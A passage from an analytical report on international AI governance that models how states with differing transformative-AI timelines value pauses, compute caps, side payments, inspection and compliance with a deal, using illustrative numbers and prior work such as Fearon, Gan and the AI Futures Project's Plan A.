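These valuations assume a constant yearly chance of arrival. If the chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same medians, the five-year pause is worth +65.4 to State A and −18.1 to State B. The valuations are further apart, but State A still favours the pause and State B still opposes it. State A would expect the ten-year cap to bind for 6.8 years, and State B would expect it to bind for three months. With a rising chance, State B would come to want the pause after about 26 years without transformative AI, whereas with a constant chance it would never want it, however many years passed.

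Risk aversion can reverse State B's answer. The formula treats a one-in-nine chance of losing 100 as a certain loss of 11. But suppose State B has 125 to lose in total, so that this loss would leave it with 25, and it minds every halving of what it has equally. Going without a pause would then be worth the same to it as having a certain 104.9. A pause leaves it with a certain 105, so it would narrowly accept. If it had 500 to lose, it would refuse. Bostrom uses a much milder aversion to risk, based on studies of how people value their health, and finds that it lengthens the best waiting times somewhat. A state with a negative stake is betting that it will win, so risk aversion should also make it less eager to race.

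The formula is most vulnerable where it assumes that a pause does nothing for the state if transformative AI would have arrived later anyway. Safety research from the pause might still be useful years afterwards. Suppose it is worth a fraction f of the stake in those cases. The value of the pause becomes

value = qS + f(1 − q)S − kD

State B now breaks even when f is about 10%. At 20%, the pause is worth +8.7 to State B and +54.8 to State A. So State B refuses the pause only if it has a long timeline and also believes that early safety work will be almost worthless by the time it matters.

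Bostrom gives reasons to hold that belief. He expects safety research to become much more productive once researchers can study the system they are worried about, so a short pause late in development would achieve more than an equally long one earlier. He also warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped, which could make f negative. Gan is less sure that later is better. If safety knowledge lasts, the best time for a one-year pause is the start of the 18-month path, even if research becomes three times as productive along the way. If half of the knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best start moves to about month 9, but waiting until then adds little, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. But this comparison covers only 18 months, and State B is asking whether today's safety research will still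 be useful in thirty years. If the methods that produce transformative AI have little in common with today's, 10% may be too high.

A pause on training also may not stop chip factories or research on better algorithms. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A company that restarts after a year can then repeat its planned progress with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it spends the rest on safety, the growth in hardware has made the pause more valuable. Bostrom fears that developers would instead use all of it at once, causing a sudden advance more dangerous than steady progress. McAleese also lists this "hardware overhang" among the factors that could increase the risk from AI. If they are right, S is smaller and could be negative. State A's valuation would fall by 6.9 for every 10 points off the stake, and State B's by only 1.1.

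Growing computing power also shortens the time a rival would need to catch the leader after breaking a pause. In Gan's paper on agreements, a rival that secretly broke a mutual pause on its first day would need 12 months. If it broke the pause after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap in capability had stayed the same until then. A leader that did not trust the other side to comply would therefore value a long pause less than the formula suggests.

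Better algorithms create a separate problem for a cap on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, it would fall to about a thousandth in ten years. A cap set just below what transformative AI required at signing would then be far too high by the end, and transformative AI could arrive without anyone breaking it. Both states would have to reduce qS to account for that possibility. State A would lose more from this reduction because it sees a 90% chance that transformative AI is within reach during those ten years, while State B sees a 21% chance.

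## When do different timelines leave no terms that both states prefer?

Both states must expect to gain from a pause to prefer it to no deal, so the only possible pauses are those the less willing state would accept. As before, both states have a stake of 100 and a yearly cost of 4. State A's median stays at 3 years, so it would accept any pause of up to 24.9 years. The table shows what happens as State B's median moves later.

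| State B's median | Longest pause State B accepts | Pause State B likes best | Its gain from that pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 24.9 years | 7.6 years | 52.3 |
| 5 years | 24.1 years | 9.0 years | 35.3 |
| 10 years | 17.6 years | 7.9 years | 10.6 |
| 12 years | 13.6 years | 6.4 years | 5.3 |
| 15 years | 6.4 years | 3.1 years | 0.9 |
| 17 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years | under 0.1 |
| over 17.3 years | none | none | none |

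State A would accept every pause in the second column, so that column also shows the limit of the zone of possible agreement. As State B's forecast changes, the zone shrinks slowly at first, and then a further change of a few years eliminates it.

### Where the cut-off comes from

The yearly gain from a pause is highest at the start, when it equals the arrival rate times the stake. If the first day is not worth its cost, no longer pause is worth it either. State B therefore accepts some pause only if

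rate × S > k

Since the rate is 0.693 / median, this becomes

median < 0.693 × S / k = 0.693 × 25 = 17.3 years

A government that cared twice as much about safety, or half as much about ordinary progress, would have a cut-off of 34.7 years, so it would accept some pause even with a median timeline of 30 years.

This condition does not depend on State A's timeline. There are no terms that both states prefer once one state's timeline passes its own cut-off, however far it is from the other's. For example, states with medians of 3 and 17 years could still agree on a pause of a few months, while two states that both have a median of 20 years could not, because neither wants any pause.

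The value of a pause also shrinks faster than the range of pause lengths both states would accept. With a median of 12 years, State B would accept a pause of 13.6 years, but its favourite pause is worth only a tenth as much to it as State A's favourite is to State A. That small gain has to cover State B's costs of negotiating and checking a deal. In Gan's paper on agreements, countries join voluntarily, so the country that gains less per unit of monitoring it pays for limits how much they can spend on monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, and enough monitoring to deter cheating at the start costs each 0.86. If a deal cost State B just 1 to set up, a median of 15 years would already rule out every pause.

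The 17.3-year cut-off assumes that the yearly chance of arrival is constant. If the chance starts at zero and rises steadily, the cut-off falls to 13.3 years. With a median of 10 years, State B would then accept pauses of 6.7 to 24.6 years but no shorter ones, because a short pause would end before the danger State B fears had begun. State B would therefore prefer no deal to a one-year pause offered as a first step.

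If early safety research has lasting benefits, the cut-off moves the other way. State B accepts a five-year pause only if its median timeline is below 15.5 years, assuming that the pause achieves nothing when AI would have arrived later anyway. If a tenth of the stake survives in those cases, the limit rises to 29.4 years. So with the same timelines, two governments could have a wide range of terms they both prefer or none, depending on how useful they expect today's safety research to remain.

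### What a side payment can repair

State B rejects the five-year pause because it expects to lose 9.1, while State A expects to gain 48.5. If State A gives State B something worth 20, State A still comes out 28.5 ahead and State B comes out 10.9 ahead. Any payment between 9.1 and 48.5 leaves both better off than no deal. More generally, some payment will work whenever

value to State A + value to State B ≥ 0

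Here the sum is 39.4.

States have often paid for things they could not get by argument. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Whether governments could make such payments for restraint on AI is a practical question, but State A's payment would still be large enough if four-fifths of its value were lost before it reached State B.

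If State A can pay State B, then with these stakes State B's timeline affects the price of a deal but cannot rule one out. Even if State B is certain that transformative AI will never arrive, it values the five-year pause at −20, which is the ordinary progress it gives up, and State A can still afford to compensate it. Each side will also think the other has made a poor bargain, since State B believes it is being paid to prevent something that probably wasn't going to happen.

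Agreement on the five-year pause depends on State A having a large stake. State A would accept the pause for itself with any stake above 29, but it would gain enough to compensate State B for agreeing only with a stake above 42.

If State A hopes to win an early race and has a stake of −30, no payment can make both states prefer a pause. The pause is then worth −40.6 to State A and −9.1 to State B, a sum of −49.6, so neither state has a gain to share. A shorter or longer pause does not help, because State B never gains more than 2.3 a year from a pause, while the two states together give up 8 a year in ordinary progress.

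In this case, the disagreement itself leaves no terms that both states prefer, as a comparison with other pairs of timelines shows. The sums in the table use unrounded values.

| State A's median (stake −30) | State B's median (stake 100) | Value to State A | Value to State B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | −40.6 | −9.1 | −49.6 |
| 3 years | 3 years | −40.6 | +48.5 | +8.0 |
| 30 years | 30 years | −23.3 | −9.1 | −32.4 |
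| 30 years | 3 years | −23.3 | +48.5 | +25.2 |

If State B adopted State A's timeline, it would be worried enough to pay State A between 40.6 and 48.5 to stop. If State A adopted State B's timeline instead, there would still be no deal, though the shortfall would be smaller. Persuading the two governments to agree on a date is therefore useful only if the date is early.

The bottom row swaps the top row's two medians between the states, and its sum is the highest in the table. A short timeline gives a stake more weight, so the sum is highest when the state that fears an early arrival expects one and the state that hopes to win expects a late one.

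### How different dates make both sides expect to win

So far each state's stake has been fixed in advance. But the date when advanced AI arrives can also affect which state wins. When it does, states that disagree about the date also disagree about who is likely to win.

Suppose State A leads in AI today. Both governments accept that the leader would win 90% of races that end within five years, because the other side would have no time to catch up, and 30% of races that end later. They have no quarrel about the quality of each other's laboratories, chips or engineers. State A thinks there is a 68.5% chance that the race will end within five years, and State B thinks the chance is 10.9%. Their estimates of their own chances are

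State A: 0.685 × 90% + 0.315 × 30% = 71%

State B: 0.109 × 10% + 0.891 × 70% = 63%

Both expect to win. The two estimates add up to 134.6%, which is 34.6 points more than can be true. The excess has a simple source:

(90% − 30%) × (68.5% − 10.9%) = 34.6%

The first bracket is how much an early finish helps the leader, and the second is how much the two states disagree about the chance of an early finish. If either were zero, the estimates would add up to exactly 100%. If State B's median were 10 years instead of 30, their sum would exceed 100% by 23.5 points.

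Showing each state what the other can do would not remove this confidence, because both already agree about their capabilities and each is drawing a reasonable conclusion from its own timeline.

The two states could also bargain over the prize itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could in principle bind themselves, before either wins a race to superintelligence, so that the winner would respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the race itself uses up nothing of value. State A will not accept a share below 71.1 and State B will not accept one below 63.5, so no division can satisfy both, because their minimum shares add up to 134.6.

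A race does have costs, though, and each state will settle for less in order to avoid its own. Write pA and pB for each state's estimate of its own chance of winning, and cA and cB for what each expects to lose if there is no deal. State A needs at least pA × prize − cA, and State B needs at least pB × prize − cB. Both can have what they need if the two amounts add up to no more than the prize, which means that

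(pA + pB − 1) × prize ≤ cA + cB

In the example the left side is 34.6, so a division acceptable to both states exists only if their expected costs from a race add up to at least that much. If each expects a race to cost it 20, as in Fearon's $100 example, their minimum shares are 51.1 and 43.5, which leaves 5.4 points to bargain over. If each expects a cost of 15, their minimum shares together exceed the prize by 4.6 points.

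The largest drawback of an AI race may be the danger of a catastrophe. Suppose a race might destroy the prize for both states and an agreement would remove that danger. If each state considered a catastrophe no worse than losing the prize, the chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 25.7% for any division to satisfy both. At the 15% that Roussel and colleagues assume for racing, the states would be 14.4 points short of such a division. That 15% would be enough if each state considered a catastrophe 48 points worse than losing the prize. The 75% chance in the AI Futures Project's scenario would leave a very wide range of divisions that both states prefer to racing.

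But the two governments may also expect different levels of danger because their timelines differ. Suppose both believe that a race carries a 30% chance of catastrophe if it ends within five years, and a 10% chance if it ends later, when safety methods are better. State B then thinks it will probably face the smaller risk. The minimum shares become 51.7 and 56.9, which total 108.6, so no division of 100 satisfies both states. If both had expected a 30% risk whenever the race ended, the minimum shares would have totaled 94.2, leaving room for an agreement. A long timeline can therefore make a state both more confident of winning and less afraid of the race.

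Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests modelling the most important countries using almost the same factors, namely their beliefs about AI's risks, its benefits, and who will reach a given capability first. He doesn't build the model, and assumes that the signatories agree on the economic benefits. Roussel and colleagues leave to later work the case in which states disagree about how harmful losing control would be. The condition above is ordinary bargaining theory, but applying it to different AI timelines still relies mostly on invented numbers like the ones used here.

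A better outcome can be available even when the zone is empty. Fearon correctly points out that rational rivals should know there is only one true chance of victory, whatever each of them estimates, and that given that chance there is always a settlement both would prefer to a costly fight. But neither state can tell from this which settlement to sign. State A would have to accept less than it thinks its position is worth, in the hope that its own forecast is wrong.

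The condition also does not predict what states will do. In work on the bargaining model of war, Fey and Ramsay find that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. The condition is consistent with both findings, because two states that each expect to win can still find terms if a race is costly enough, and two states with plenty of acceptable terms may fail to settle on any.

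### When disagreement does no harm

A wider gap between two states' timelines does not always worsen the prospects for a deal. It does in the table at the start of this section, but there only State B's median changes, and only in one direction.

Some disagreements about timelines make almost no difference. If State A's median is 3 years and State B's is 10, their preferred pauses are 7.6 and 7.9 years long. State A wants a pause urgently but sees little danger left to avoid after several years, while State B sees less danger in any one year but expects it to last longer. These two effects nearly cancel, so negotiators could ignore the dates and argue about something else. Reducing State A's median from 3 years to 1 also leaves the zone unchanged, as long as State B's limit is the lower of the two.

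Other disagreements about timelines make agreement easier. When the state that hoped to win had the long timeline, the sum of the two values was +25.2, higher than when both states shared either timeline. Disagreement also lowers the states' combined estimates of victory if State B is the leader. State A expects the race to end soon and gives itself only a 29% chance of catching up in time, while State B expects a long race and gives itself only a 37% chance of staying ahead. These estimates add up to about 65%, which leaves more than a third of the prize to bargain over even if racing costs nothing.

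In the example race, an early finish raises the leader's chance of winning by 60 percentage points and lowers its rival's by the same amount. Safety aside, the leader therefore has a reason to want an early finish and has little to gain, or even something to lose, from a pause. The state behind has the opposite incentives. The worst combination is a leader that expects AI soon and a rival that expects it late. The leader then refuses to stop because it expects to win soon, and the rival refuses to pay it to stop because it sees no hurry. If the leader instead expected AI late and the rival expected it soon, the leader would have less to lose from stopping and the rival would have an urgent reason to pay.

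Risk aversion can make a deal possible without changing either state's forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a guaranteed 20% of the power in a world with superintelligence is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of all of it. Suppose each state values a share of the prize by its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as the whole. State A would then accept a guaranteed 50.6% of the prize in place of its 71% chance of everything, and State B would accept a guaranteed 40.3% in place of its 63% chance. These shares add up to 90.8%, allowing for rounding, which leaves enough for a division that both states prefer even if racing costs nothing. Fearon thinks most leaders are at least somewhat averse to gambles of this kind, with Hitler as a possible exception.

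Shared uncertainty is different from disagreement but has a similar effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one number controls how reliably a lead in capability decides the race, and they interpret it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When they double it, two equally matched states need less harm from losing control for each to keep to a mutual pause. By the paper's formula, the harm needed falls from about 1.6 times the value of a safe win to about 0.8. Neither state can then be sure that it would benefit from sprinting. Two governments with different median timelines could both be in this position if their distributions are very wide.

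Finally, two parties can both gain from a deal because they disagree. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob must decide how to share a cake before they see it. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, Bob is 90% sure that it is green, and each knows that the other disagrees. If they agree to split the cake, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets it all when it is red and Bob gets it all when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

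Neither side cares what colour the cake is, and the second agreement, the bet, is better only because they disagree about the colour. If both thought that red and green were equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each and they would split the cake. With these payoffs, anyone more than two-thirds sure of their own colour would prefer the bet to the split. State A is 68.5% sure that transformative AI will arrive within five years, and State B is 89.1% sure that it won't, so both would prefer the bet, though State A only narrowly.

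Critch and Russell name treaties among the possible uses of their result. In their example, Alice and Bob disagree about a cake, and a robot gives it to whoever turns out to be right. An AI treaty would be harder to arrange, because the date superintelligence arrives affects the value of what the states are dividing as well as which state is right. The states also have no equivalent of the robot to carry out the deal. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, once one state has superintelligence, it will no longer have a reason to share power with the other.

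## Which terms could both states accept without agreeing on the date?

A high cap works a little like Alice and Bob's bet over the cake, except that neither state has to pay the other. State B gives up almost nothing unless State A is right about the date. With the same stake of 100 and yearly cost of 4 as before, both states gain from a ten-year cap just below transformative AI, whereas State B loses from a ten-year pause. Each government could sign the cap even if it thought the other's forecast was absurd.

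### Where to put the ceiling

A ceiling "just below transformative AI" is hard to set because nobody knows where that point is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges the same problem with its own limits, since no one can say what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous AI. States could set a ceiling so low that it is in effect a pause, or so high that it has no effect.

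| Ten-year cap | Value to State A | Value to State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling just below transformative AI | +65.7 | +16.3 |
| Ceiling so low that it binds from the first day | +50.1 | −19.4 |
| Ceiling with an even chance of being too high | +32.8 | +8.2 |

Both states like the first row best, but if the ceiling is going to be wrong, State A would rather it be too low and State B would rather it be too high. Their disagreement about the date therefore leads them to disagree about how many FLOP the ceiling should allow.

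This second disagreement is easier to settle, because both states would prefer many of the wrong ceilings to no deal. State B sees a 20.6% chance of gaining 100 from the cap, an expected gain that would offset 5.2 years of lost progress. It would therefore accept a ceiling that it expected to bind for about half of the ten years. State A would accept a ceiling with a 50% chance of being useless, although it would feel badly protected. Negotiators who wanted both states to sign would have to risk setting the ceiling too high rather than too low.

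A high ceiling also lets developers get very close to danger, where inspectors have the least time to react. Computing power piles up in the meantime, which Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares to tinder. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks. Companies might also have discovered powerful techniques that the deal forbade them to use, and a defector could adopt all of them at once.

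This danger reduces the stake, but the cap can still benefit both states after a large reduction. With a stake of 30, it is worth +2.6 to State A and +1.9 to State B, and State A would refuse it only if the stake fell below 27. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he wants each country to be able to disable or destroy the data centres that the other builds after signing. That would remove much of the danger if the deal failed, provided that each country was willing to use this power.

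### Paying for restraint

Suppose State A doesn't trust any ceiling and insists on a ten-year pause. The two states would still gain a combined 30.7 from it, so both would be better off if State A gave State B something worth between 19.4 and 50.1. They would need to work out what State A could hand over.

Advanced chips are an obvious form of payment, since State B expects decades of ordinary progress and could use them throughout. But a country also needs them to build transformative AI. The AI company Anthropic argues that the United States should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, and warns of an "authoritarian triumph" built on American computing power. A payment in chips would fail if State A expected it to do more than 50.1 points of harm.

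Chips that could serve customers but could not train large models would avoid some of this harm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such chips among the technologies that governments should start developing early. It also describes a simpler method, connecting a group of perhaps 128 chips closely to each other but giving them only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed for training across many such groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical monitoring. State B could then serve customers, the use it values most, while State A gave away less of the training capacity it fears.

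Lower tariffs would not directly help State B build AI, and State A could raise tariffs again if State B broke the deal. A later government in State A could also raise them for reasons unrelated to AI, so State B would discount the promise. If State B counted each promised point as half a point, State A would have to offer about 39 points, which it could still do.

Payments in money have another weakness. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a technology race in which research takes an unpredictable time, some discoveries harm both sides, and the first to reach transformative AI gains a large advantage. Suppose the leader keeps racing and pays the laggard each year to stay out. Once the laggard can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails,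 because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing discoveries can sustain an agreement where money does not. The laggard gives up the most dangerous research and receives some of the leader's other results, so it stays close enough to threaten to start racing again. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The bargain can work even if neither side can observe perfectly what the other is doing. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, since a leader that is far enough ahead can win the race outright.

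Different timelines make this last condition harder to meet. A government that expects the race to end in three years sees a one-year lead as close to decisive, and one that expects it to last thirty years sees the same lead as trivial. So if State A is ahead, it may think the gap is already too large for sharing to be worthwhile, while State B thinks it has plenty of time to catch up.

Payments may work better in a mutual pause than in Stafford and Trager's model. There, the leader continues while the laggard stops. In a mutual pause both stop, so the lead stays the same and the laggard keeps its threat. State A could also pay yearly. Over a five-year pause, State B would lose just under 2 points a year, and with yearly payments of that size, neither state would ever owe the other much.

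### Renewable pauses and conditional terms

The states could also pause for one year and then decide whether to renew. A one-year pause is worth +16.6 to State A and −1.7 to State B, so a small payment from State A would cover State B's loss. State B would never have to commit for more than a year at a time based on a forecast it rejects.

Renewal dates would let both states take new evidence into account, but that alone gives State B no reason to agree to a first pause. State B can watch the same evidence without pausing, and it sees only a 2.3% chance that transformative AI will arrive in the meantime. A short first pause may also gain State A too little to compensate State B. If the chance of arrival starts at zero and rises steadily, a one-year pause is worth +3.4 to State A and −3.9 to State B, so no payment between them could leave both better off. A two-year pause, worth +18.5 and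 −7.7, would still be possible because State A could cover State B's loss.

States may also reach a point where they can no longer renew a pause. In an illustrative example in Gan's paper on agreements, growing computing power makes a pause steadily more expensive to monitor, and both countries gain enough to cover the cost only until month 18.9. With reviews every six months, they could renew the pause at month 18 but not at month 24. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out even the first pause.

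The states could agree on what each will do if a certain event happens, instead of pausing on a fixed date. The negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius pointed out that different forecasts can create joint gains, as in the bet over the cake. Suppose State A promises to pay State B 10 points in five years if AI development has not yet reached a cap just below transformative AI. State A expects to pay only 3.1 points on average, while State B expects to receive 8.9, so State A could offer the promise in exchange for a lower ceiling. The promise would not work with a pause, because nothing could then happen to show whose forecast was right. A payment due after transformative AI arrives is much less reliable, since money may be worth little by then and the winner may be too powerful for anyone to collect from it. The states can also make the restriction itself depend on conditions.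 The US think tank IFP proposes that the government set thresholds for automated AI research, and that companies that pass them have incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI or making further research safer. State B would give up little by accepting such a rule if it expected the thresholds to stay out of reach for decades, but both states would first have to agree on a test whose result they would trust.

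### Building inspection early

Caps, renewals and conditional terms all need inspectors, and both states can reasonably start arranging for them now. According to a United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI, inspectors can measure computing power, and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. Today or in the near future, inspectors could check roughly where the chips are and how companies divide them between training and running models.

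Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in data centres and set up cameras to check that they stay there. Most other methods need years of research first. One of the faster ones is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which could check that the chip was doing what its owner declared. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial equipment for Plan A would cost less than ten billion dollars, and equipping each new data centre would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to its cost.

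Suppose that building an inspection system takes two years and sacrifices 0.4 points of value, a tenth of what a year's ordinary progress is worth. If the states start now, they can act on a warning two years sooner than if they wait for the warning before building. State A puts the chance that transformative AI would otherwise arrive in that two-year gap at 37%, and State B puts it at 4.5%. With 100 points at stake, State B breaks even on starting now if it sees a 9% chance that the two governments would use those two years to restrict AI, while State A breaks even at 1%.

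Counting chips may be easier now than it will ever be again, which gives State B a reason not to wait until the danger is closer to build the same system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that the longer governments wait, the more AI hardware is likely to spread and the less concentrated its supply chain is likely to be. Chip smuggling is another reason to start early. Kokotajlo worries that China may one day want a deal but be unable to prove its good faith because it won't know where its own chips are.

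Inspection can leak military and commercial secrets, and a state that hopes to win an early race may not want a tool that makes stopping easier. But Scher and Thiergart note that many inspection methods would also help a government enforce rules on its own companies, even if it never signed a treaty.

### A halt that starts at once

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, shows what a deal with almost no waiting period could require. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into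 better algorithms, which could otherwise make AI more capable without larger training runs. People could still use existing AI.

The halt would cause losses from the first day, because developers already train models above the ceiling, and it could last for decades. If it lasted 20 years, it would be worth +19.0 to State A and −43.0 to State B. The sum is negative, so no side payment could make the halt acceptable to both states. With these numbers, a side payment could work only if the halt lasted no more than about 16 years.

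State B would therefore object first, although 4 points a year may overstate what it would lose. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at today's level would still transform society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. If each state lost only 2 points a year from the halt, the halt would be worth +59.0 to State A and −3.0 to State B, and a small payment from State A would be enough for State B to accept.

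MIRI's team bases its case more on the size of the danger than on its date. It argues that accepting even a 10% chance of human extinction would be inconsistent with how governments treat other risks. State B could accept this argument and keep its 30-year median, but at a cost of 4 a year, it would need a stake of 216 to accept a 20-year halt.

A state that leads in AI might object more strongly than State B. MIRI's team concedes that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement. For a state with a 3-year median and a stake of −30, which expects to turn such a lead into victory, a 20-year halt would be worth −109.7. The team has also drafted a version that phases in the full agreement, which would postpone some of State B's losses but do little for a leading state that thinks the race will be over in three years.

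### A ceiling that rises

Plan A requires less at the start. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

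After the deal in 2029, companies would continue to train and sell better models under a ceiling that both countries raised together. *Introducing Plan A* says that they would go as fast as they could without compromising on safety, until the halt in 2035 at the level of top human experts. AI at that level would already be transformative by Karnofsky's test. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. Plan A therefore permits transformative AI but holds back superintelligence, and the two governments would have to compare their dates for superintelligence to tell whether they disagreed about it.

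Suppose State A's median forecast for superintelligence is 3 years after 2029 and State B's is 30 years after. Plan A then resembles an eleven-year cap. With the usual stake and yearly cost, it would be worth about +64 to State A and +17 to State B. State B would expect the cap to hold back its companies for only slightly more than one of those eleven years.

Plan A also imposes burdens that start at signing. Each country would have to declare its computing power, admit the other's inspectors to its data centres, and let its AI companies' research become public. State B could tolerate these burdens as long as they took less than about 1.6 points a year from it. A one-year halt at the start, for instance while inspectors located the chips, would take about 4 of its 17 points.

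Because companies would publish their methods, the United States would lose its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China, but says China would concede something in return, because the plan would lock in some of the American advantage in computing power. If those concessions were unbalanced, he says, negotiators could add and remove terms until both sides could accept the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any terms would satisfy both states. He argues that Washington would be most likely to reject the terms that would attract Beijing, which are access to algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

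This objection concerns who wins more than when AI arrives, but its strength depends partly on the expected date. A leading state that expects superintelligence in thirty years could share its algorithms with little loss, because they would be obsolete long before then. One that expects it in three years would be giving up something valuable, perhaps to a rival that hardly wanted it.

Kokotajlo expects China to refuse a deal for as long as it believes that time is on its side and that loss of control is not a serious danger. He thinks it may change its mind if it comes to expect superintelligence within a few years and sees that it will not catch up by then. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that a confident rising power would accept such an invasive deal to avoid a decline it doesn't expect. The post puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and lists many industries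 in which China is ahead. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker. The United States would then have more reason to want one, as the side that is falling behind usually does.

The post's other main objection is that Plan A never says how the two governments would decide what to allow. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives way. Plan A's author replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure. But a rising ceiling needs a new decision at each step, and the two states would argue about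 the date again because State A would see many steps as possibly the last safe one, while State B would see most of them as routine.

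## Would each state keep to a deal after signing it?

A state can prefer a deal to no deal and still have good reason to break it. Suppose two villages agree to leave a shared fishing ground alone in spring. Both gain, but each would gain more by fishing there at night while the other keeps to the agreement. A state compares the deal with no deal when deciding whether the terms are acceptable, but when deciding whether to keep to them, it compares complying with cheating while its partner complies.

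In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides almost all international cooperation into two linked phases, in which states first bargain over terms and then enforce them. He models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither cheats than if both do. Enforcement may be easier if the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat has more future cooperation to lose. State A, with its median of 3 years, expects much less of that future before transformative AI arrives than State B does with its median of 30. So the timeline that makes State A keener to sign may also make it less likely to keep the deal.

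### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues model this choice between restraint and cheating. In each round, two countries choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk, and the game ends when AGI arrives. In the model's notation, A and B on their own are payoffs, not the two states.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round |
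| A | Payoff to the country that develops AGI first |
| B | Payoff to the other country |
| x | Chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first if its rival accelerates (between 0 and 0.5) |
| c | Harm to each country when AGI arrives, if either has accelerated |
| C | Return to each country from a round without AGI, if both stay at the baseline |
| D | The same return if both accelerate |
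| E | The same return to a country at the baseline whose rival accelerates |
| F | The same return to a country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline |

If both countries stay at the baseline, each has an even chance of coming first. A round is then worth (1 − p)(0.5A + 0.5B) + pC to each of them. A country that accelerates alone gets (1 − p)((1 − x)A + xB − c) + pF. Restraint pays better when

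((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The term (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the value of the better odds a country gets by accelerating alone. Subtracting c gives its net gain if AGI arrives. The right side is what it loses in ordinary returns if AGI doesn't arrive, and (1 − p)/p is the odds of arrival in that round.

If the countries choose only once, ordinary returns don't affect their choice. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the better odds are worth more than c. If they are worth less, it is a coordination game, in which each country will show restraint if it expects the other to.

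In this model, p does not depend on what the countries choose, so mutual restraint makes AGI safer without delaying it. The deal is therefore closer to a shared safety rule than to a pause. Breaking a real pause would also bring AGI nearer, which would matter most to a state that thought AGI was already close.

### Two forecasts in one game

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same p. This report extends their model to two states that disagree about p, using invented numbers. Each state judges the deal by its own timeline, with rounds of one year. For State A, p is 0.794 and the odds of arrival are 0.260. For State B, p is 0.977 and the odds are 0.023.

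Let A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. If AGI arrives, accelerating alone gives a state better odds, worth 16, but does harm worth 10, for a net gain of 6. Suppose that in a year without AGI, accelerating alone lowers the state's ordinary returns by 1 point, so C − F = 1.

State A: 0.260 × 6 = 1.56, which is more than 1, so it accelerates

State B: 0.023 × 6 = 0.14, which is less than 1, so it complies

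State A signs the deal in good faith. When AGI arrives, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each state and mutual acceleration is worth 50, so both states prefer the deal unless they lose too much through restraint before then. But State A would do even better by breaking it.

Now let c = 20 and C − F = −1, so that accelerating alone is dangerous if AGI arrives but advantageous until then. The state that expects AGI later now has the stronger reason to break the deal.

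| | c = 10, C − F = 1 | c = 20, C − F = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| State A (median 3 years) | 1.56 against 1: accelerates | −1.04 against −1: complies |
| State B (median 30 years) | 0.14 against 1: complies | −0.09 against −1: accelerates |
| States that comply | Those with a median above 4.5 years | Those with a median below 3.1 years |
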